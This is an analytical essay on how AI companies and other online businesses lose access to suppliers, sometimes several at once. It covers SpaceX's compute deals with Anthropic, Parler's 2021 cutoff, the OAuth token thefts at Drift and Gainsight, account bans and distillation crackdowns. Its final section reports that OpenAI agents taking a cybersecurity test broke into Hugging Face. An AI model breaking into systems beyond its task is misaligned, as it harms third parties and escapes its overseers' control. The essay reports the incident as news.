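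SpaceX's need for revenue is the main reason to expect the arrangement to last. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg's source identified it as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). That is about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI facilities and equipment in the second quarter alone, so it needs large tenants, and evicting a rival would make it hard to attract new ones. SpaceX is more likely to use its termination right as leverage over price, especially while computing power is scarce.

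Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). But Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to harm it, and Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs until 2036.

However, long contracts do not necessarily guarantee supply. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity. Those terms concern Anthropic's obligation to pay and give little indication of whether a supplier could stop serving it.

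### Replacing the machines in 90 days

If SpaceX gave notice on both agreements in the spring of 2027, Anthropic would have three months to build replacement capacity, rent it elsewhere, or manage with less.

A developer that received notice from SpaceX could not build a replacement data center in time. Even Colossus 1 took more than a year to complete, and a replacement would probably take longer, because Musk's engineers worked unusually fast and started with an existing factory building. Work on the site began on April 24, 2024. Epoch AI's first estimate of working chips, equal to 25,000 H100s, is for day 109. It estimates that the site reached 100,000 on day 131, 200,000 on day 299 and its full 276,000 on day 454. A developer that started an identical project on the day it received notice would have no working chips when SpaceX switched off the old ones, and would wait another year for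 the last of the new ones.

Anthropic would also need to replace more than Colossus 1. SpaceX's June prospectus described about 325,000 chips across both sites for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3,850 per chip. At that price, $3.1 billion would rent about 800,000 chips. The actual number is probably lower, since newer chips cost more to rent and do more work, but the computing power Anthropic would need to replace has clearly grown a lot since June.

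Renting would be quicker if anyone had spare machines. Anthropic's prospectus describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so 90 days is at most a quarter of its normal lead time. Anthropic also says customers already want more computing power than it has. SpaceX would have machines available, but Anthropic's competitors would be the most likely to rent them.

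Anthropic's remaining option is to do less with the machines it still has, and it has room to do so. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Free users accounted for up to 7%, and the other 66% or more went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

It is harder to say how much of its total supply Anthropic would lose. The SpaceX agreements will cost about $37 billion a year at the full rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, which would put SpaceX's share at about 36%. If Anthropic had 100 units of computing power and lost 36, it would have 64 left. Serving paying and free users would take 34 of these if the split had not changed since early 2026, leaving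 30 for training and research, down from 66.

On these figures, every customer could keep using Claude, but Anthropic's research would shrink by more than half. Paying customers would start to lose service only if SpaceX supplied well over 66% of Anthropic's computing power. SpaceX's share is unlikely to be that high in early 2027, though it may be above 36% because other suppliers will still be installing equipment. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, since suppliers charge different prices.

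Moving the work would also take effort, because software written for one kind of chip often runs poorly on another. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, but it also uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and AMD. It already serves Claude on several kinds, so three months is probably enough to move its customers. Moving a large training run is harder, because thousands of chips have to work closely together for weeks.

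A 90-day notice would therefore mainly set back Anthropic's next models. Existing customers might face tighter limits and slower improvement, and SpaceXAI could use the same machines to train Grok. If SpaceX cut the connection without notice, in breach of contract, the effects would be much more like those of September 3. Anthropic could sue, but its customers would get errors until engineers moved their requests to other machines. Anthropic restored Claude within three hours that morning, though it had no reason to expect the Memphis machines to stay off permanently.

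## When many suppliers cut off one customer: Parler and Drift

If SpaceX took back its machines, Anthropic would still have its other suppliers, but a customer is much worse off when its suppliers leave together. In January 2021, the social network Parler lost its web host, both major app stores and at least six smaller suppliers within days. In August 2025, several companies cut their connections to Drift, an AI chatbot, after thieves stole the keys it held to its customers' data.

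In both cases, the main question is whether each supplier had its own evidence or was imitating the others.

### Parler's last weekend online

Parler was a social network that went offline almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, but it depended on outside suppliers much as an AI product does now. Its host was Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which it paid more than $300,000 a month, according to BuzzFeed News. Parler said it had 15 million accounts. It removed few posts, which attracted many conservatives and some extremists.

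On January 6, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, and some Parler users called for more violence. Google, Apple and Amazon, Parler's three most important suppliers, dropped it that weekend. The reasons below come from Google's press statement, quoted by the trade publication DCD, Apple's statement to 9to5Mac, and letters from Apple and Amazon that BuzzFeed News obtained.

| Date | Supplier | Decision | Stated reason |
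|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, January 8 | Apple | Gives Parler 24 hours to improve its moderation | "Planning of illegal and dangerous activities" |
| Late on Friday, January 8 | Google | Removes Parler from its app store | Posts seeking "to incite ongoing violence in the US" |
| Saturday, January 9 | Apple | Removes Parler from its app store | Parler "has not taken adequate measures" |
| Saturday, January 9 | AWS | Announces that it will suspend Parler late on Sunday | "A very real risk to public safety" |

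Amazon's decision did the most damage. After Apple's ban, people who already had Parler on their iPhones could keep using it, though without updates. But AWS ran Parler's servers, so when it suspended the account on the night of January 10, the network went down for everyone, including users who had never threatened anybody.

Smaller suppliers left at about the same time. *Cloud Providers in the Channel Flee From Parler* (Teal, 2021) reports that Twilio (text messaging), Okta (login management) and Zendesk (customer support software) had cut Parler off by January 11. Chief executive John Matze says in Reuters' *Parler CEO says social media app, favored by Trump supporters, may not* that Parler also lost the payments company Stripe, its Scylla database and the workplace messaging app Slack.

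Matze first told users that Parler might be offline for up to a week, but the outage lasted longer because he could not find a new host (Koswanage, 2021, *Parler CEO says site will be shut longer than expected*). On January 21, Parler still had only a bare-bones page, which it ran through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). The network returned on February 15, five weeks after Amazon cut it off.

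A willing host might not have been enough if it rented its machines from Amazon. DCD reports that in 2019 Amazon told the press it was working with the host of 8chan, an extremist forum, to make sure the forum did not use AWS indirectly.

### Whether Amazon followed Apple and Google

Google removed Parler first, but Apple had apparently issued its ultimatum earlier that Friday, so Google may have known about the threat of a ban and been influenced by it. Apple waited for Parler's answer and judged it inadequate before removing the app. Both companies could read the posts themselves, so neither needed the other's decision as evidence.

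Amazon's case is less clear because it had plenty of evidence of its own but had held much of it for weeks without acting. In late November 2020, a Reddit user began sending AWS reports of death threats on Parler. AWS replied on December 13 that it had passed the reports on to Parler, but most of the posts were still online in January. Amazon later told a court it had warned Parler nearly two months before the riot, according to Engadget's *Amazon says it spent months warning Parler about violent posts*. Amazon's letter of January 9 mentions 98 posts it had reported over several weeks.

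In the letter, Amazon said it was acting now because violent posts were increasing and, after the riot, there was a serious risk that they would lead to more violence. Amazon also had little confidence in Parler's new plan to have volunteers find and remove such posts by hand.

Both reasons are credible. Parler later admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence" and blamed it on a rush of new users from Twitter after it banned Trump. This resembles overload spillover, except that the newcomers overwhelmed Parler's moderators rather than its servers.

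But Amazon was also under pressure that it didn't mention in its letter. A group of its employees and Representative Ro Khanna publicly demanded that it drop Parler. DCD asked in an article why AWS was still hosting a network that Google had already removed, and Amazon's announcement followed. *Apple, Amazon remove Parler over accusations the platform helped incite Capitol attacks* (Gurman and Day, 2021) describes Apple's and Amazon's decisions as part of a "growing backlash".

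Amazon's letter is evidence that it was not simply imitating Google and Apple. Amazon wrote on Saturday that it had discussed the violations with Parler by phone "yesterday and this morning", so it was already pressing Parler on Friday, before Apple removed the app and perhaps before Google did. Most likely, the riot changed Amazon's view of evidence it already had, and Google's and Apple's decisions made it easier to act that weekend. Without those decisions, Amazon might have given Parler more time.

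Imitation seems more likely among the smaller suppliers, because a company that sends text messages or manages logins has less reason to study a customer's posts than the company that stores them. Matze said on Fox News that "every vendor" had left on the same day, including Parler's lawyers, according to TVNewsCheck. He also said that potential new suppliers turned Parler down because Apple and Google had not approved it, according to Slashdot's *Parler CEO Complains Vendors 'All Ditched Us Too'*.

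That is the most direct claim of imitation in the Parler case, but Matze had an interest in making it, since he was accusing the technology companies of coordinating an attack on a competitor. A new supplier could also have refused for purely commercial reasons, because a social network unavailable in the main app stores might not be able to pay its bills for long.

### The lawsuit to restore service

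Parler sued Amazon on January 11 and asked the court to order AWS to restore its service while the case continued. It claimed that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor, broken its contract and unlawfully interfered with Parler's business. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the request on January 21 and gave her reasons in the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021).

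On the conspiracy claim, Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight". Parler argued that Amazon had punished it while sparing Twitter, whose users posted similar things. But AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, so it could not have suspended it. An Amazon executive also swore that, as far as they knew, Amazon and Twitter had never discussed Parler.

Rothstein did not decide whether Apple or Google had influenced Amazon, because Parler's claim concerned only Twitter. Proof of such influence probably would not have helped Parler anyway, because the antitrust law it relied on forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company that sees a rival drop a customer and independently does the same has not made an agreement.

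Parler's contract claim depended on two clauses. One let either side end the contract if the other had broken it and failed to fix the problem within 30 days. Parler said it should have had those 30 days. The other clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, which it did whenever the customer was in breach. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke Amazon's rules, so the 30-day period gave Parler almost no protection.

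Parler said that losing its hosting threatened it with "extinction". Rothstein accepted that such harm might be irreparable, but she noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of it. She also rejected the idea that the public interest required Amazon to host violent posts so soon after the riot. Parler could still pursue its claims after the ruling, but damages awarded later would not have put the site back online in January.

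### The stolen keys at Drift

The companies that cut off Drift were reacting to a theft, not to anything Drift or its customers had said. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To make it useful, customers connected it to their other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep records of their clients and deals.

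Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password. Drift held tokens for many customers, and anyone who copied one could read whatever Drift was allowed to read until someone canceled it.

Hackers stole these tokens and, from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, used them to copy data from Salesforce accounts (Paganini, 2025, *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*). They searched the data for more keys, including keys to customers' Amazon cloud accounts.

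Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* reports that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the connections together. The app was also removed from AppExchange, Salesforce's store for add-on software.

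Salesloft's public notice mentioned only "a security issue" and asked customers to reconnect. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not say anyone had stolen tokens. Google's security researchers warned of the theft on August 26.

Salesloft had said the theft affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. By August 29, Google had found that the hackers had also taken tokens for other connections, and it told customers to treat all of them as compromised (Decipher, *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens*, 2025). On August 9, the hackers had used some of these tokens to get into a small number of Google-hosted email accounts. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, Google revoked the affected tokens and disconnected Drift from its email and office software.

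Salesloft, Salesforce and Google were all responding to the same stolen tokens, and there is little sign that they were imitating one another. Salesloft was shutting off its own product's connections, Salesforce was working with Salesloft, and Google had found intrusions into accounts on its own service.

Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* (2025) says the hackers compromised more than 700 organizations, while CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* says "up to 700". These figures cover only the theft. The revocation on August 20 affected every customer that had connected Drift to Salesforce, whether or not hackers had touched its data, and nobody seems to have published how many there were.

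The revocation came too late to prevent most of the harm, since the hackers had been copying data for at least ten days, but it made the stolen Salesforce tokens useless. Tokens for other services stayed valid longer because Salesloft had underestimated the extent of the theft. A company connected to Drift would have taken a serious risk by waiting for proof that hackers had reached its own systems.

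### Gainsight and the spread of precaution

Three months later, other companies did not wait. Gainsight, which sells software that helps businesses keep their customers, also held tokens to its clients' Salesforce accounts. On November 20, 2025, Salesforce announced that it had revoked the tokens of all Gainsight's apps in response to a breach, according to ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach*. Salesforce had found suspicious activity in its own records.

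By 9 p.m. Eastern Time that day, Gainsight was reporting that its access to Zendesk had also been revoked "as a precaution" (Pingoru, *Gainsight incident*, 2025). HubSpot, which makes marketing software, and Gong, which records and analyzes sales calls, paused their connections too. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that all three companies said they had no evidence that their own systems were affected.

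Google went further and disabled sign-in to Gainsight with Google accounts. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025), Gainsight's running record of the incident, attributes this to "an abundance of caution". Customers who relied on that login could not get into Gainsight until they set up another one. Google wanted Gainsight to cancel its tokens, replace its secret keys and pass a security assessment before Google restored the login.

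The Gainsight disconnections are the best evidence of imitation in these cases. Zendesk, Gong and HubSpot "paused connections independently", according to Krempges. That means they had no joint plan, but each could still have acted because it saw Salesforce do so. The order in which the connections returned also suggests that Salesforce's example mattered. On December 5, Gainsight told customers to expect the others back after Salesforce, though each company would do its own review. Salesforce allowed Gainsight's main product to reconnect on December 10, followed by HubSpot on December 18, Gong on December 19 and Zendesk on December 24.

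Imitation of this kind can be sensible. Salesforce could see activity that Zendesk could not, so its decision was useful information, and the Drift incident had shown that a thief with one set of tokens may well have others. Zendesk also risked less by cutting the connection than by leaving it open. If it cut the connection unnecessarily, its customers would lose it for some weeks, but if it left a stolen token working, it could not get the data back.

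The precaution still caused problems for many people. Salesforce also disconnected Gainsight products that ran on separate systems. The security firm CrowdStrike examined five of them and found no sign of an intruder. Mandiant investigated the main product, and both firms had finished by December 8. Yet customers of three of the five products CrowdStrike examined could not begin reconnecting to Salesforce until December 27, more than two weeks after customers of the main product.

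In January, customers who had reconnected found that their Salesforce connections stopped working after 30 days, even if they were in constant use, and could not be renewed early. One customer called this "a forced service outage every 30 days". Salesforce and Gainsight removed the limit later that month.

It is hard to say how many customers lost access without being at risk. Google's researchers counted more than 200 Salesforce accounts that the hackers might have reached, while Gainsight's chief executive said only a handful of customers had confirmed thefts, according to Particle News. Salesforce could not have known on November 20 which figure was closer to the truth. The quick first cutoff is therefore easier to defend than the slow return of products that investigators had already cleared.

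### Two AI companies in 2026

Klue, which sells an AI system that collects information about its clients' competitors, suffered a similar theft in June 2026. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, reported in its alert *Klue OAuth Breach and Salesforce Data Exfiltration* that hackers used an old account to steal tokens for Salesforce, HubSpot, Slack, Google Drive and several other services, and that Klue detected the breach on June 12. Klue revoked the affected tokens and disabled its own connections. Salesforce "separately" disabled the Klue app on June 17, according to Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data At LastPass, Recorded Future, And Other Cybersecurity*.

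Martin's *OAuth Hacks Return* reproduces a statement in which Salesforce said that its security teams had "recently detected unusual activity" involving the app. Salesforce therefore had its own evidence, though Klue's breach was already known. It cut every customer's connection to the app, but described the possible theft as affecting only "a subset of customer data".

On the night of October 16, an intruder got into an old system at OpenCode, which makes a programming assistant that can use models from many developers. OpenCode's paid service, Console, stored customers' API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so that a whole team could use them. The breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console's users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

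OpenCode could warn these users but could not cancel their keys. Only the developer that issued a key can do that, and until it does, anyone with a copy can run up charges on the owner's account. Some users learned of the breach from their bills. One reported losing $1,700.

Anthropic revoked the Claude keys it thought had leaked, Google suspended projects in which it detected misuse, and OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to restore users' access and refund what the attackers had spent, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026). Anthropic acted quickly, and by October 18 its employee Lydia Hallie had said that it had canceled all the suspected keys, as 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026) reports.

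Google acted on misuse it had seen itself, and the differences among the three responses suggest that none was simply copying another. All three seem to have kept serving OpenCode, so the other 98.6% of Console's users could keep working. This response was much narrower than Salesforce's to Gainsight, and it was possible because OpenCode could tell quite early whose keys were at risk.

Even when the developer revokes only the stolen key, several of a company's programs may stop working because they all use that key. A suspension by Google could affect a customer's whole project. One user reported that Google suspended a project after someone else ran up about €200 of charges on it.

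## When one developer cuts off many accounts

One developer can cut off many customers at once because it uses the same detection software and rules for all of them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Many presumably belonged to spammers and fraudsters, but some belonged to people and companies that had done nothing wrong.

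### From warning signs to a ban

No developer has enough staff to read all its customers' conversations, so enforcement starts with software. Classifiers flag requests that seem to break the rules, and other programs look for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts sharing a payment method. Staff may then review what the software found. Depending on the result, Anthropic warns the customer, suspends the account or closes it. Anthropic gives three grounds for a ban: repeatedly violating its usage policy, signing up from a country it does not serve, and breaching its terms of service.

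A suspension can affect more people than the one who broke a rule. Anthropic can put a whole organization "on hold" for unusual activity, even if an employee's account is in good standing. It also bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the customer's entire account. If a few patients at one dental clinic used a software company's booking assistant to write threats, Anthropic would warn the software company. If Anthropic then suspended that company, every clinic using the assistant would lose it.

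Banned users can appeal by logging in and filling out a form. They filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to figures that No AI Lockout, a campaign by users, took from Anthropic's site. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11% while bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes or reviewing appeals more generously. Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because fraudsters can open a new account instead of appealing, and some innocent users give up without appealing.

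For correlated withdrawal, the total number of mistakes matters less than whether they happen together. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly suspended in a given month. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 companies lose access in a typical month, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose the mistakes all come from one faulty rule, which once every 100 months matches the harmless requests of a popular accounting tool and suspends the 1,000 companies that use it. The average is still 10 a month, but all 1,000 companies lose access on the same day, and their appeals go to a review team that normally handles 10 a month.

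### Belo's lost Saturday

According to Mint, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo on April 18, 2026. Belo is a Latin American company whose app offers international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Anthropic's Safeguards Team wrote that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy, and that staff had reviewed them. The team did not say what the signals were or which rule they violated.

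Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that Anthropic had taken down a legitimate company without explanation and that the only way to appeal was a Google Form. According to Financial Express, he said his colleagues had lost "integrations, skills, conversation histories". Integrations connect Claude to a company's other software, and skills are saved instructions for particular tasks. Unlike Fable 5's users in June, Belo's staff lost every Claude model and the work stored in their accounts.

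Belo's staff could still use Google's Gemini. Molina said that switching was not critical but took time, because the conversation history and the processes built around Claude did not carry over. He planned to use OpenAI's Codex for programming if the suspension continued. He described disruption to his staff's work but not to Belo's app, so its customers may not have noticed.

Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's first post. It emailed him to say it had investigated the appeal and to apologize for the inconvenience. Molina said the suspension was "apparently" a false positive. He credited his posts on X for the reversal, while the email mentioned only the appeal. Both may have contributed. A widely read complaint could have moved Belo's appeal up the queue, and a company with fewer followers might have waited longer.

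Anthropic has good reasons to act before it explains, because a warning gives a thief time to finish and a detailed explanation helps a fraudster avoid detection next time. Those reasons are weaker for an established company with 60 users, which Anthropic could have telephoned. The staff review did not prevent the mistake. A reviewer who sees only the flagged requests, and does not know what the company does, may easily confirm the flag.

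### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

Seven weeks after the Belo case, OpenAI mistakenly suspended many accounts at once. According to Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), it began investigating login problems at 9:26 a.m. Eastern Time on June 5 and announced nearly two hours later that "an issue" had led to incorrect suspensions. By 12:09 p.m. OpenAI considered the affected services, mainly login and Codex, recovered. Just after 3 p.m. it reported that users had their accounts back, but two hours later it was still finding more people it had suspended. It finished repairing accounts and subscriptions at 2:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began investigating.

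OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or explain the fault in its status notices. If a software error suspended the accounts, this was an outage. Belo's case was a withdrawal, because Anthropic's staff looked at the evidence and decided to cut Belo off.

The two mistakes took about the same time to repair, but OpenAI's was easier on its customers. OpenAI recognized its own error, looked for the people affected and emailed them, whereas Molina had to persuade Anthropic that it was wrong. A mistake that affects many customers at once is easier to discover because they complain together. To the developer, a single wrongly suspended company looks much like the many fraudsters who also say they are innocent.

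### Google and the users of OpenClaw

Many customers can also lose access together when the developer correctly finds that they broke a rule they did not know about. OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on the user's own computer and does tasks such as handling email and browsing the web. It needs a model to run on, and some people gave it access to Gemini by connecting it to Antigravity, Google's programming tool, with the OAuth token from their subscription. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* explains that this cost them much less than using the API. The top subscription was a flat $250 a month.

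Google began blocking these users over the weekend of February 21–22, 2026. Varun Mohan, who ran Antigravity, wrote on X that a "massive increase in malicious usage" had slowed the service for everyone else. He said Google had limited capacity and needed to cut off the users quickly. He also acknowledged that some of them had not known they were breaking the terms, VentureBeat reports. In many cases, more than 90% of an account's traffic came from outside tools, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

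Users complained that they had paid a high price, received no warning and found no explicit ban on OpenClaw in the terms. Some also said they had lost their entire Google accounts. Google said it had cut off access only to Antigravity. One user posted an email from Google about a disabled account, but it did not mention OpenClaw, so the cause may have been different. Others said they had lost access to Gemini CLI, a separate programming tool, which suggests that the block was at least somewhat wider than Google said.

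OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI about a week before the crackdown. VentureBeat calls the timing "particularly pointed" because Google was cutting off a tool with ties to its main rival. Google's decision can also be explained without the rivalry, since its rule covers all outside tools and a program that runs around the clock on a flat subscription can cost far more to serve than a person typing.

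Anthropic had already changed its consumer terms to impose a similar ban on using subscription tokens in outside tools, according to Business Today (2026), and it added technical checks to keep such tools from posing as Claude Code. Steinberger still preferred Anthropic's approach, writing that it "pings me and is nice about issues" while Google "just... bans". Suspending an account stops the use the customer paid for as well as the unapproved use, while refusing requests from an unapproved tool stops only the latter.

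On February 27 Google announced that it was "welcoming back everyone" it had restricted, in a statement that DeepakNess (2026) reproduces. It kept the rule and named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code as forbidden tools. Google advised anyone who wanted to use Gemini with them to get an API key, which means paying by use. The rule is reasonable, but Google could have announced it clearly and given users a week to comply. That would have meant tolerating the extra traffic for only a few more days.

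Bans continued after the amnesty. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person describes running OpenClaw on Moonshot AI's Kimi. An old test had left Antigravity in the settings as a fallback, OpenClaw switched to it, and Google banned the account. Another subscriber, in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, complains that the appeal form had a checkbox but no space for an explanation. Molina had made much the same complaint about Anthropic.

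### Customers with the wrong owner

Developers also restrict customers' access because of who owns them or might buy them. In June 2025, Anthropic reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, which sold an AI programming assistant. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly cited the possible purchase as a major reason, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay published under ChatGPT's byline.

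Anthropic would understandably not want to supply its main competitor, particularly with a product that OpenAI could use to win over programmers. But Kaplan's reason was that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, not anything Windsurf had done. Windsurf's users risked getting a worse product because of a sale that had not happened. Its founder and former chief executive, Varun Mohan, later went to work for Google, not OpenAI. Eight months after Anthropic's decision, he explained to OpenClaw's users why Google had cut them off.

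In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. It said that OpenAI had used Anthropic's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms against building a competing product. OpenAI responded that its own API remained available to Anthropic. Hetzscholdt's essay points out that the line between copying a product and comparing it with one's own is unclear. A small company has to guess where its supplier will draw that line.

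In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. It attributes the ban on use in China to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026) and the extension to national security. It argues more broadly that Chinese developers could copy American models' abilities and pass them to the military and intelligence services.

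That argument is strongest for a subsidiary that builds AI and weakest for one like a hotel chain in Singapore with a Chinese parent. The hotel chain cannot regain access by behaving well, and an appeal won't help if Anthropic has identified its owner correctly. An ownership rule makes correlated withdrawal very predictable, because every subsidiary of the same parent loses access for the same reason. It is also easier to apply than the nationality rule in the June 2026 order, because a company's owner doesn't depend on which employee is using the account. However, a company can hide its owner or buy access through someone else.

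### Distillation and the 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing it to Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

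The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit on each account would therefore miss much of the activity, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. Its example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic also looked at IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users.

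Detecting distillers by their usage patterns puts innocent customers at risk of being cut off. A company that tests its own product by sending Claude thousands of similar questions may look a little like a distiller. People who buy Claude from an unauthorized reseller face a greater risk. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. If Anthropic bans the accounts, it also cuts off the unrelated customers, who may not know that their reseller was unauthorized.

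The bans are also easy to get around, because the networks replace each closed account with a new one. Caixin Global reports that in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using another 25,000 fraudulent accounts. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alleged in a joint advisory that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also said Moonshot had used Fable 5, although Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies.

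The agencies recommended improving detection, changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence. Changing the answers would leave an account open but make its outputs less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without an error message, which might be harder to notice and appeal than a ban. Anthropic says it is developing such measures and wants to avoid harming legitimate customers.

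Other American companies worry that the campaign will go too far. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter defending distillation as an essential technique and asking for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. The agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that some critics see irony in the complaint, because the developers making it are defending lawsuits over the writing and art they used to train their own models.

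### Sharing evidence without acting together

The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed this, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had written in February that it was giving technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and authorities.

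The developers do not seem to decide together whom to cut off. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He attributed this to antitrust law, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Competitors that agree to refuse a customer risk breaking antitrust law, which Parler invoked against Amazon. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

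Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle. The companies are fierce rivals, and each has reasons not to tell the others how its detection works or who its customers are. SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong to the Forum. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI announced on September 30 that it had disrupted a distillation campaign, and that it linked part of the campaign to Moonshot without offering hard evidence. If OpenAI gave other developers no more than that, they could not easily check the accusation before closing accounts on their own services.

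The government can share intelligence with developers without any agreement among them. The White House said in April that it would tell American AI companies about distillation campaigns and the tactics behind them, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). September's advisory gave every developer the same six company names on the same day. If several developers then tightened their checks on customers linked to those companies, the advisory would be a common cause, and the developers would not have needed to copy one another.

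Congress is considering a bill that would allow closer cooperation. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced it on July 23. It would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share information or help one another against listed dangers, including distillation by Chinese companies when it seriously threatens national security. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose. Just Security's article supports the bill, though its authors advised the sponsors on it.

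Closer cooperation would make it harder for a banned distiller to move to the next developer. It would also make mistakes more harmful if developers treated one another's suspicions as proof. Belo still had Gemini in April because Anthropic's mistake did not affect its account at Google. If Google had received the same false warning and acted on it, Belo would have lost its fallback as well.

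## OpenAI's pauses after its own agents caused incidents

In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its research because it no longer trusted the safeguards around its AI agents. No government had ordered the pauses. They affected unreleased models, so customers kept their existing services. On September 28, OpenAI also canceled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of problems with the model itself.

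### The August slowdown

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two models took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal research model was mainly responsible, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to everyone that month.

OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it, according to its July 28 update (OpenAI, 2026). It also stopped running its leading models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it restart.

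On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have "critical" hacking ability under the company's own rules for dangerous models. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, citing both this finding and the Hugging Face intrusion. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many projects waiting to move to more secure systems.

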